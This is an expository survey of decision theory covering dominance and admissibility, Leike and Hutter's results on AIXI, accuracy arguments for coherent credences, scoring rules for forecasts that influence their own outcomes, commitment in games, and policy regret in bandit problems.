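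With four bets and two outcomes, however, there are sixteen states. Suppose a participant thinks there are 30 balls of each colour, plus one brown ball that would win only the bets on "red" and on "green or blue". The expected payoffs are about $34 for "red", $33 for "green", $66 for "red or blue" and $67 for "green or blue". These match the common preferences, so a slight doubt about the experimenter's description of the urn can be enough to explain them.

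The canonical state space also makes it harder to recover a person's probabilities from her choices. Savage's method requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. Schipper considers someone who can choose whether to own a firm and ends up with either $100 or nothing. This gives four states and sixteen such functions. One of them pays $100 in every state, including the state in which both owning and not owning the firm yield nothing. Only four of the sixteen assign to every state an outcome that some available action would produce in that state.

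### Environments that respond only to actions

A similar result holds for agents that learn over time. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a prior over all computable environments and chooses actions to maximise its expected reward. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that no policy does at least as well as such an agent's policy in every environment and better in at least one. This property, which he called Pareto optimality, is admissibility with environments as the states.

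Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then showed that every policy has this property. Their setting has deterministic policies, finitely many actions and observations, and rewards between 0 and 1, with both extremes possible. Later rewards count for less, so the total stays finite. They prove the result by constructing a "buddy environment" for any policy that a rival supposedly dominates.

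1. Since the rival does better in some environment, there is a history that both policies could produce, after which they take different actions at a time when future rewards still matter.
2. The buddy environment first produces the observations and rewards of that history.
3. It then pays 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's next action, and 0 forever if the agent does anything else.

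The original policy earns more than its rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it. A program can compute the buddy environment even if the policy is uncomputable, because the program needs to store only one history and one action.

Two versions of the theorem place different conditions on the class of environments. The 2015 version applies to any class that contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including ones that may end. The version in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), requires only that the class contain every computable environment that never ends. Leike and Hutter note that the buddy environments need only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes.

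The lack of content comes from including, for each choice, an environment that rewards it and punishes every alternative. It doesn't depend on predictors, because these environments respond only to actions the agent has taken and have no access to its policy.

Leike and Hutter also found that priors can favour almost any policy while giving every environment positive weight. They start with an ordinary prior of this kind and a computable policy. They then add an environment that behaves exactly as the prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives rewards of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose the agent is about 99 per cent confident that it is in this new environment. Following the policy never gives it evidence to the contrary, and departing is worth less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as the policy's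 expected value under the original prior is above 0.01.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal for some prior of this sort, at least in the situations the agent can reach by following it. Another prior makes all policies equally good. Hutter had described Pareto optimality as "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal". That remains true, but every policy meets this condition.

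### Which environments to allow

The urn problem with red, blue and green balls shows that Wald's theorem is just as empty without assumptions about the world. The player has eight rules that don't randomise. If an answer can only be right or wrong, there are 2⁸, or 256, response functions. If we assume that the player's rule doesn't affect which ball is drawn or which urn it comes from, only six remain, one for each combination of urn and colour.

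This assumption is act-state independence, but it doesn't exclude any of the eight rules. Any two rules name different urns for at least one colour, and each would be right if a ball of that colour came from the urn it names. Four rules become inadmissible only when the player also knows how many balls of each colour each urn contains. We can then average over the draws, which leaves two states, one for each urn.

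So a restricted list can be needed even without a predictor, but the usual restrictions are easier to check. The player can count the balls in each urn, and the count is the same whatever rule she uses. By contrast, a buyer who has always inspected has records only of crates packed for a buyer who inspects. To infer anything about what the supplier would pack for her if she stopped, she needs a further assumption, such as that he treats all buyers with the same plan alike.

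Some restrictions come from beliefs about how an act produces its effects. Heckerman and Shachter consider a doctor who can recommend a treatment or advise against it. The patient may or may not take the treatment and may or may not recover, which gives four outcomes and sixteen states. If the advice can affect recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment, four of these states are impossible. In those four, the patient would make the same decision about the treatment either way but would recover after only one of the recommendations. A doctor who thinks encouragement alone can help a patient shouldn't rule out these four states.

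Other restrictions limit how strongly the environment responds. For example, a predictor might fill the opaque box with probability F(p) when the person one-boxes with probability p. Always one-boxing dominates all other policies if F rises by more than 0.001 per unit of p everywhere for every predictor on the list, and always two-boxing dominates if F always rises more slowly than that. A list with predictors of both kinds leaves both policies admissible. Even with a well-chosen list, an admissible policy may not be optimal for any prior, because the set of payoffs may not be convex.

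Karni and Schipper disagree about how to justify leaving states out. Savage's cook can break an egg into the bowl or into a saucer, and Savage lists only two states, a good egg and a rotten one. Karni adds two states in which breaking the egg into the bowl and breaking it into the saucer would give opposite results. Savage's shorter list presupposes that inspection is infallible, and Karni thinks the decision maker should judge whether it is. On his view, a state is null if the decision maker regards one of its outcomes as impossible. Schipper objects that theorists often drop states ad hoc, and that a person's choices within the shorter list can't show that she regards the missing states as impossible.

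Karni's answer is enough for someone making her own decision, but not for someone criticising another person's. A critic who calls a policy irrational because another policy dominates it must also show that the other person should exclude the environments in which the dominated policy would do better.

Restricting the prior raises the same difficulty. Universal priors commonly give more weight to environments that short programs can produce, but the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Leike and Hutter regard the computers used to define their bad priors as unnatural. One could require that a computer be easy to simulate on some reference machine, but they point out that someone must then choose the reference machine.

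They mention one class of environments in which these priors do little lasting harm. In an ergodic Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action, and no mistake permanently cuts the agent off from better situations. This excludes buddy environments, which punish a single action forever. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, its Bayes-optimal policy eventually does almost as well as a policy designed for the true environment. The guarantee concerns the long run, so it doesn't help with a single choice between two boxes.

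### Doing without separate states

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the central theorem, needs no special list of states. Every proposition has a value as well as a probability. Since Jeffrey's formula doesn't require states to be independent of acts, the outcomes themselves can serve as the states:

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) u(o),

where π is an act or a policy. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calls this the state-free method. In one of its examples, a person can have £10 for certain or let someone toss a coin for £20 or nothing. If she takes the £10, nobody tosses the coin, so "heads" and "tails" are awkward states. The method needs only the fact that choosing the toss gives an even chance of £20. In the same way, the buyer can evaluate an inspection plan directly from the probabilities of the results she expects if she adopts it.

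The drawback is that each policy now has a single value instead of a payoff in each state. Unless we add a list of independent states, we can't ask whether one policy dominates another, or use the complete class theorem to derive a prior from the fact that nothing dominates a policy. The agent must already have the probabilities P(o | π), and if nothing restricts these probabilities, they can be chosen to make any policy best. For example, a two-boxer could believe that people who take both boxes usually find the million.

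Jeffrey's theory derives probabilities from preferences instead, and causal decision theorists can do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce proved a general theorem of this kind that yields either evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. So this approach doesn't settle whether to one-box or two-box either.

Preferences between propositions may also not determine the probabilities. Suppose a person gives each proposition X a value V(X) between −1 and 1, with 0 for a proposition that is certain to be true. We can multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + V(X)/2 and divide its value by the same number. The new probabilities still obey the probability axioms, the new values still satisfy Jeffrey's formula, and the ranking of propositions stays the same. For example, if rain and no rain each had a probability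 of 1/2, with values of 1 and −1, rain now has a probability of 3/4 and a value of 2/3, while no rain has a probability of 1/4 and a value of −2. Two people can therefore have all the same preferences even if one gives rain a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 3/4.

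## Facts that depend on the agent's own beliefs

Another argument for having probabilities concerns only the accuracy of a person's beliefs, not their preferences between acts. A *credence* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a claim. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. These credences break the rules of probability, which require them to add up to 1.

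We can measure inaccuracy by squared error, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. The forecaster's total error is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 0.5 in either case, so that pair is more accurate whatever the weather.

Credences that obey the rules of probability are *coherent*. Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a lower squared error in every state. Joyce extended the result in 1998 to a range of other measures of accuracy. To conclude from this result that rational credences are coherent, one also needs a claim about value. Pettigrew (2015) begins the argument with the claim that accuracy is the only source of epistemic value for a credence.

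The proof is short for one claim and its negation. Let x be the credence in the claim, y the credence in its negation, and d = x + y − 1. Subtracting d/2 from each credence gives a coherent pair. If the claim is true, the error falls from (1 − x)² + y² to (1 − x + d/2)² + (y − d/2)², a drop of d²/2. If the claim is false, the error falls by the same amount.

On a graph, the coherent pairs form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the correction moves an incoherent pair to the nearest point on that segment. The new point is closer than the original pair to both ends, which represent the two possible states. With more claims, the coherent credences form a larger convex set, and the nearest point in it is again closer to every possible state.

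De Finetti also gave a version of the argument that uses bets. As Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, incoherent credences commit a person to judging each of several gambles fair even though together they are certain to lose money. The forecaster would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and would lose 20 cents either way. Many philosophers think this shows only that incoherence loses money, and they hoped the accuracy argument would show why incoherent credences are a bad way to represent the world.

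The accuracy argument adapts the framework of practical decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, it keeps the states but replaces possible acts with possible credences. The argument therefore needs its own independence assumption, that the facts don't depend on the person's credences.

### A sentence about one's own credence

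Let L be the sentence "your credence in L is below 1/2", addressed to a particular person. The table shows the total squared error for L and its negation.

| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | Error if L is true | Error if L is false | Error of a person who has these credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
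| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The credences in the first row add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. The pair (0.25, 0.75) dominates them because its error is 0.125 lower whether L is true or false. But switching to that pair would make L true and raise the person's error from 0.25 to 1.125.

No coherent pair does as well as the first row. A coherent pair gives L a credence of x and not-L a credence of 1 − x. If x is at least 1/2, L is false and her error is 2x². If x is below 1/2, L is true and her error is 2(1 − x)². Either way, her error is at least 0.5. The lowest possible error among all pairs, coherent or not, is 0.25, and only the first row achieves it.

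In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie concluded from such cases that rationality sometimes requires incoherent credences. If a person should have the credences that are as close to the truth as possible, and in these cases only incoherent credences are, then she should have incoherent credences.

The trouble can arise without self-reference of the kind in the liar paradox. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* gives a causal example. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that she will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5. The most accurate credences are then 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which again have an error of 0.25.

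Coherent credences are also unstable here. If the person knows that her credence in L is 1/2, she can infer that L is false and should lower her credence to 0. That would make L true, so she should raise it to 1, which would make L false again. Carr finds both incoherent and unstable credences unattractive, so she doesn't think examples like this favour either side.

### Epistemic bribes

Also in 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described cases in which accuracy seems to require an obviously unreasonable belief. Konek and Levinstein discuss the most troublesome one in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. In it, Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a probability of 1 − 0.5x of coming out.

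Emily can match her other ten credences to that probability. Her expected squared error is then

(1 − x)² + 10(1 − 0.5x)(0.5x) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This is 2.5 if she believes what she sees and 1 if she is certain that no child is there. Denying what she sees makes her completely wrong about one child but completely right about ten others. With four children in the summerhouse, the expected error would be 1 for every x, so on this measure taking the bribe lowers her expected error whenever there are more than four. Other measures of accuracy give different thresholds, but Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a successful bribe for any of them.

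Greaves doubted that any plausible accuracy-based theory could avoid recommending the bribe. But Caie and Greaves appeal to different intuitions. It is hard to say what a reasonable person would believe about L, whereas everyone agrees that Emily should believe there is a child in front of her.

### Holding the facts fixed

Joyce replied to Caie by separating the act of adopting credences from the credences themselves. Before a predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist might take a pill that turns her into a one-boxer, yet still judge the later one-boxing irrational. Similarly, adopting incoherent credences about the handstand might be a good act that leaves the student in a bad state of belief.

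Carr answers with a different handstand case, in which the student's chance of success equals her credence that she will succeed. Counting only the claim that she will succeed, a credence of n has an expected squared error of n(1 − n). This is zero if she is certain that she will succeed or certain that she will fail, and positive otherwise. Both certainties are coherent, so Joyce can't say that the student has chosen well but ended up with bad credences.

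Carr nevertheless thinks that a credence of 0.5 is reasonable. The teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, and it would be odd for the same evidence to support certainty of either but no credence in between. She concludes that credences should follow the evidence even when other credences would certainly be more accurate. This requires a rule that holds the facts fixed when comparing credences. If the student starts with a credence of 0.5 and changing it doesn't affect the facts, becoming certain of success has an expected error of 0.5, while staying at 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25.

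Carr acknowledges a problem with this rule. The student knows that if she were certain of success she would have no error, so 0.5 can't be the error she expects to have. It is an average that includes a case in which she is certain of success but fails, and the teacher has ruled that case out. Carr therefore thinks that defenders of coherence need to justify the rule by something other than the claim that belief aims at truth.

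Konek and Levinstein use an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record. They use this to argue that acts are good insofar as they change the world to fit our desires, while beliefs are good insofar as they fit the world. A belief that makes itself true therefore gets credit for being true, but no extra credit for having caused the fact.

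On their view, taking the bribe is a good act for someone who wants only accuracy, but it leaves Emily with irrational beliefs. Once she has taken it, she knows that all eleven children are outside, so she also knows that a credence of 1 that each child is outside would fit the world better than her own credences do. If she adopted those credences, some of the children would probably stay indoors, but this doesn't affect how well the credences fit the world as it is.

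This reply seems right for Emily, whose evidence about the first child is the same whatever she decides to believe. It gives less guidance about L. With the facts held fixed, the accuracy argument again rules out incoherent credences, but any coherent pair the person adopts will fit the resulting facts worse than some other pair. So the reply supports coherence but doesn't identify any credences the person could settle on.

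Judging credences by their effects also has difficulties that don't involve bribes. Carr points out that a person's beliefs about her own credences depend logically on those credences. If effects count, being certain of one's own credences is always better, so nobody could rationally doubt their own introspection. Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, adds that a person may be unable to consider all the ways the facts could depend on her credences. Her expected accuracy is then often undefined, and the theory can't separate reasonable credences from unreasonable ones. He is less certain that bribes and required incoherence refute the theory, since a simple theory that works in most cases may be right about the surprising ones.

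### Facts that the agent neither observes nor controls

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, argued from sentences like L that the usual justification of Bayesian probability covers only facts that a person neither observes nor controls. That justification is that anyone who doesn't use Bayesian probability could predict better in every possible world, which assumes that the facts don't depend on the person's beliefs.

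He defines these facts by treating the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what directly influences what. The agent is one point in the diagram. A fact is in her past if a path of arrows leads from it to her, and in her future if a path leads from her to it. A fact with no path in either direction is *space-like separated* from her, a term he takes from physics. In his picture, an agent knows her past and controls her future, so she needs probabilities only for space-like separated facts. L is in her future because her credence determines whether it is true.

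Garrabrant added that future observations often depend both on the agent and on facts space-like separated from her. For example, what she sees in a crate depends on her opening it and on how many of the bolts are cracked. She should use ordinary probabilities for the number of cracked bolts, which then improve her beliefs about what she will see.

One commenter objected that historians and detectives are uncertain about the past, as is anyone who watches a coin land under someone's hand. Garrabrant's definition partly avoids this objection because it depends on what has influenced the agent's reasoning and observations, not on when events happened. A hidden coin that has had no such influence counts as space-like separated. But a reply in the discussion conceded that the separation isn't always clean. If someone sees a few tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the bias has influenced what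 she saw, yet she still doesn't know what the bias is.

The same critic said that most future facts, such as the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth, don't depend on anyone's beliefs. That date isn't a counterexample, because nothing about the agent affects it, so it isn't in her future in Garrabrant's sense.

A better objection is that some justifications of probability don't rely on accuracy. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from requirements on how a logic should handle uncertainty. These requirements don't involve time or influence, so Garrabrant's argument doesn't affect the derivation. However, the theorem doesn't show that coherent credences will be more accurate, and for L they aren't. Garrabrant's claim therefore holds for dominance arguments but not for every reason to use probabilities.

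The critic also suggested including the agent in the model and applying Bayesian reasoning as usual. This works if some credence remains correct after the agent accounts for the effects of holding it, but no credence in L does.

### Forecasts that influence their own subject

Another commenter recalled a prediction game whose players learn that their best strategy is always to write down their true probability. This does not hold for a market on whether the market's own last bet will be under 50 per cent.

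Economists and statisticians reward forecasters with *scoring rules*, which assign a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with fixed beliefs gets the highest expected score only by reporting those beliefs. Negative squared error is one example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of the independence assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

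In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked what happens without this assumption. They were partly interested in AI systems that would only make predictions. Let f(p) be the probability the forecaster assigns to the event if she publishes the forecast p. The forecast is honest and self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that p is a *fixed point* of f. If f is continuous, it always has at least one fixed point. For L, it has none, because f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2.

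In their example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers react to the forecast. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. With squared error on the event as the penalty, an honest forecast of 10 or 90 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.09. But a forecast of 100 per cent makes the probability of a run 94.6 per cent, for an expected penalty of only 0.054. This is the lowest available, so the newspaper does best by announcing that a run is certain. Its forecast is wrong by 5.4 percentage points and nearly guarantees the run.

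Honesty is rarely optimal, as a short calculation shows. At a fixed point, a small change ε in the forecast has almost no direct effect on the expected penalty, because the scoring rule is proper. But it also changes the probability of the event by about εf′(p), which changes the expected penalty by about εf′(p)(1 − 2p). The forecaster can therefore lower the expected penalty by raising or lowering the forecast, unless f′(p) is zero or p is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version for smooth, strictly proper rules. If f is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability that an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point is zero.

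When a forecast influences the event it predicts, the forecast with the best expected score can have a large error even if the influence is modest. For example, suppose forecasts are scored by squared error and each percentage point in the forecast moves the event's probability by at most 0.2 points. The forecast with the best expected score can still differ from the resulting probability by up to 10 points.

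How much a better scoring rule can help depends on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper rules keep every optimal report arbitrarily close to honest. If the influence is also weak enough to guarantee a single fixed point, these rules can keep the report close to that point. But they are impractical because the stakes must vary exponentially. A client might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

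In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan had already found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with two outcomes and audits. But Chan assumed particular forms of influence, while Oesterheld and colleagues allowed any function f.

A rule that rewards honest reports may still give the forecaster a reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. With two outcomes, the rules that keep reports nearly honest favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. The newspaper could then report almost honestly and still have an incentive to cause a bank run.

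Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider forecasters who don't optimise their influence. Such a forecaster treats the probability that resulted from its last forecast as fixed and reports it as the next forecast. If the forecasts converge, they reach a fixed point that depends on the starting forecast, not on which fixed point has the best score. The same procedure applies to models that shift the population they predict. For the bank, forecasts that start at 50 per cent fall to 10 per cent, and forecasts that start at 70 per cent rise to 90 per cent. For L, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

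## Opponents and copies that respond to the decision rule

People who react to a forecast usually don't care about the forecaster's score. An opponent in a game has their own payoffs and can look for the best reply to a rule they know or expect. Wald's theory already includes an opponent, but that opponent never learns the decision rule.

### Nature as an opponent

Wald interpreted a statistical problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. Nature chooses the true distribution, the experimenter chooses a decision rule, and the experimenter loses an amount equal to the rule's risk under that distribution. Wald used John von Neumann's definition of a game, in which each player chooses "in complete ignorance of the other". Nature therefore can't react to the rule, so the definition includes act-state independence.

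Wald conceded that Nature hardly wants to maximise the experimenter's risk, but he thought it perhaps reasonable to behave as if it did, since its choice is unknown. An experimenter who does so will choose a *minimax rule*, which makes the highest risk in any state as low as possible. Nature's best strategy is a *least favourable prior*, which makes the lowest expected risk that any rule can achieve as high as possible.

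In every finite problem, the highest risk of the minimax rule equals the lowest expected risk under the least favourable prior. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Wald extended to many infinite problems. The minimax rule is therefore Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior. Its risk is at most this common value, V, in every state, so its expected risk is at most V under any prior, and no rule has an expected risk below V under the least favourable prior.

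Lyapunov points out in *Statistical game* that it is sometimes easier to find the least favourable prior first and then use it to find the minimax rule. In the earlier example with two urns, a player who names urn 1 only on seeing green has a risk of 3 if the urn is urn 1 and 1.2 if it is urn 2. For a player who names urn 1 on seeing blue or green, the risks are 1 and 3.6. The least favourable prior, which makes the lowest attainable expected risk as high as possible, gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11. Both rules then have an expected risk of 24/11, or about 2.18. Every mixture of them is also optimal for this prior, but only the mixture that uses the first rule with probability 13/22 has this risk whichever urn it is.

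The player keeps this guarantee even if Nature knows the probabilities in the mixture. The guarantee fails if Nature also sees which of the two rules the player has drawn. Nature could then pick urn 1 against the green rule and urn 2 against the other, which would raise the average risk to about 3.25. The player would then do better to use the green rule every time, because its risk is at most 3.

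### Randomising against someone who knows the rule

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the least favourable prior gives each of the opponent's moves a probability of 1/3. Every policy, including always playing rock, has an expected payoff of zero against this prior, so a player who holds it has no reason to randomise.

The reason to randomize in rock-paper-scissors appears only when the opponent's move depends on the player's policy. Suppose she plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, q and s. Her expected payoff is q − s if the opponent plays rock, s − r if he plays paper, and r − q if he plays scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero. An opponent who knows the policy will pick the move that gives her the lowest payoff, so she gets 0 if the three probabilities are equal and less than 0 otherwise. For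 example, she gets −1 if she always plays rock, and −1/4 if she plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

Expected payoff can therefore explain why she should randomise, but only if she uses a different belief about the opponent for each policy. For example, if she always plays rock, she should expect the opponent to play paper. The complete class theorem instead gives her a single prior for evaluating all policies, and under the prior it gives for equal mixing, every policy has the same expected payoff.

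Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed strategy to announce in advance is also the one that guarantees the highest expected payoff. A player who uses it loses nothing if the opponent learns the probabilities. Wald's assumption that Nature doesn't know the experimenter's rule is therefore harmless when the rule is minimax, provided that Nature can't foresee the random draws. In games that aren't zero-sum, whether the opponent knows the rule can matter a great deal.

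### Best replies and dominated strategies

Game theory has a version of the complete class theorem in which the states are the opponent's possible choices. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it has a higher payoff against every choice the opponent could make. In 1984 the economist David Pearce proved that in a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent exactly when no other strategy or mixture of strategies strictly dominates it.

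A strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, because it does worse than the dominating strategy against every choice and therefore does worse on average under any belief. For the other direction, suppose that a strategy s is not a best reply to any belief. Then for every belief, some alternative has a higher expected payoff than s. Consider a zero-sum game in which the player chooses an alternative and scores how much more it earns than s against the opponent's choice. By the minimax theorem, some single mixture of alternatives has a positive expected score against every choice, so it strictly dominates s. Wald used the same device in his proof for infinite problems, where he scored rules by their excess risk.

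Pearce also proved a version for ordinary dominance, in which the better strategy may sometimes tie. A strategy is undominated in this sense exactly when it is a best reply to a belief that gives every choice of the opponent positive probability. This matches the strong form of the theorem for finite decision problems.

Both results compare strategies against a belief about the opponent that doesn't depend on which strategy the player chooses. This makes sense if the players choose at the same time, without any information about each other's choices, but not if the opponent observes the strategy and then replies.

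### A visible commitment

In the following game, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff. Conitzer uses the same game with Row's payoffs lower by 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives Row a payoff 1 higher than Down whether Column chooses Left or Right, so Down isn't a best reply to any belief about Column's choice. If the players choose at the same time, Column expects Up and chooses Left, and Row gets 2. But if Row visibly commits to Down before Column chooses, Column's better reply is Right, and Row gets 3.

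Row can do better still by committing to a mixture. If Row plays Up with probability p, Column expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right. Column therefore chooses Right when p is below 1/2, and Row's expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. When p is above 1/2, Column chooses Left and Row's expected payoff is 1 + p. When p is 1/2, Column is indifferent, and Row's expected payoff is 3.5 if Column chooses Right and 1.5 if Column chooses Left.

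Holding Column's reply fixed always favours a higher p, because Up gives Row 1 more in both columns. But this comparison omits the drop of 2 in Row's payoff when p passes 1/2 and Column switches to Left.

If Column doesn't break the tie in Row's favour, Row has no best commitment. Row gets 3.49 with a probability of 0.49 and 3.499 with 0.499, but can't get 3.5 with any probability. Game theorists usually assume that Column does choose Right at the tie. Conitzer justifies this on the grounds that the game in which Row moves first has only one equilibrium where Column plays a best reply to every possible commitment, and in that equilibrium Column chooses Right at the tie.

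*Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that this fragility is typical of mixed commitments. In games whose payoffs contain no exact coincidences, the best commitment under this tie-breaking rule is either a stable single act or a mixture that is unstable when the other player's replies change slightly. Row would be wise to accept slightly less than 3.5 by playing Up with a probability somewhat below 1/2.

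The commitment also has to be binding. If Row merely announces Down, Row can still gain 1 by playing Up, and Column will expect this and choose Left. Column must not see the result of the random draw. If Row tosses a coin and then visibly commits to the result, Column replies to whichever act came up, and Row averages 2.5, which is less than Row would get by committing to Down for certain.

Conitzer describes an efficient way to find the best commitment. For each of Column's replies, we consider the mixtures that make that reply best for Column and find the one that gives Row the highest payoff. For Left, the best choice is to play Up for certain, which gives Row 2. For Right, it is the even mixture, which gives Row 3.5, so Row should commit to the even mixture. Each search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly even when it is large. Nobody knows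 a comparably fast method for finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game with simultaneous choices. Several security operations have used optimal mixed commitments.

### Opponents who adapt over time

In a repeated game, an opponent can react to a player's earlier actions without seeing the player's policy. Online learning researchers study this with a *bandit* problem. In each of T rounds, the player chooses an action, suffers a loss between 0 and 1 set by an adversary, and observes only that loss. An *oblivious* adversary fixes the loss of every action in every round before play begins, while an *adaptive* adversary can also make the loss depend on the player's earlier actions.

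In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), even an adaptive adversary chooses its loss functions in advance. The loss in round t is fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), where x₁ to xₜ are the player's actions so far. Choosing in advance doesn't weaken the adversary, because the functions specify a response to every possible history. The player's actions therefore affect the losses without affecting the functions.

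Researchers usually judge a player by *regret*, which compares the total loss with that of the best single action y:

Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

The second sum changes the action in round t but keeps the history that the player actually produced. As Arora and colleagues observe, this is the loss in a strange situation where the adversary reacts to the player's real actions while the player secretly takes others. They propose *policy regret* instead:

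Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

This definition compares the player's loss with the loss the player would have suffered by choosing y from the start. Both definitions use expected losses if the player randomises, and they agree if the adversary is oblivious.

#### Tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma shows how far the two measures can diverge. Each of two players can cooperate or defect, and the table gives one player's payoffs.

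| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* offers one interpretation, that the members of a group may all do worse because each rationally pursues their own goals.

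Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. A player who always cooperates earns 3 per round. If the opponent's moves are held fixed, defecting would have earned 5, so the player's ordinary regret is 2 per round. A player who always defects earns 1 per round after the first and has no ordinary regret, because cooperating against those same moves would have earned less. But this player's policy regret is almost 2 per round, because always cooperating would have earned 3.

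No strategy keeps both ordinary regret and policy regret low against tit-for-tat. Each time a player cooperates, their ordinary regret relative to defecting rises by at least 1, so a player with low ordinary regret can cooperate only rarely. Their average payoff then falls towards 1, while constant cooperation would have earned 3. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that the two measures can conflict in this way, so that a player who does well on either must do badly on the other.

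They also proved that the conflict disappears if both players use low-regret learning algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that the last few moves barely affect what the algorithm does next. Several standard algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, because the opponent's last move completely determines its next one.

#### What a learner can guarantee

The 2012 paper also gives a short proof that no player can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In the first round, the player takes some action y with positive probability p. The adversary sets every loss in that round to 0. From then on, every action has a loss of 1 if the player started with y, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), but repeating any other action from the start would have given a loss of 0. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Ordinary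 regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in every round. This adversary resembles the buddy environments of Leike and Hutter, which also punish a single action forever.

An adversary can also exploit a learning algorithm it knows. EXP3 is a popular bandit algorithm that gives each action a probability and lowers the probability of actions with high losses. An adversary that can reproduce its calculations can set each action's loss equal to that action's probability. EXP3 then moves towards equal probabilities and keeps losing at a steady rate. A player who stuck to one action would lose less and less per round, because the adversary's copy of EXP3 would keep lowering that action's probability, and therefore its loss.

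The positive result requires an adversary with a bounded memory, whose losses depend only on the current action and the last m actions before it. The player takes a standard algorithm and slows it down, repeating each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The algorithm receives only the average loss of each batch. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the player's policy regret is at most

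τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by the length of a batch. The second accounts for the first m rounds of each batch, when the adversary may still be reacting to the previous action. The last covers any leftover rounds. If R grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the best batch length grows like T^(1/3), and policy regret grows like T^(2/3). The player then needs eight times as many rounds to halve the average regret per round, compared with four times as many if policy regret grew like the square root of T.

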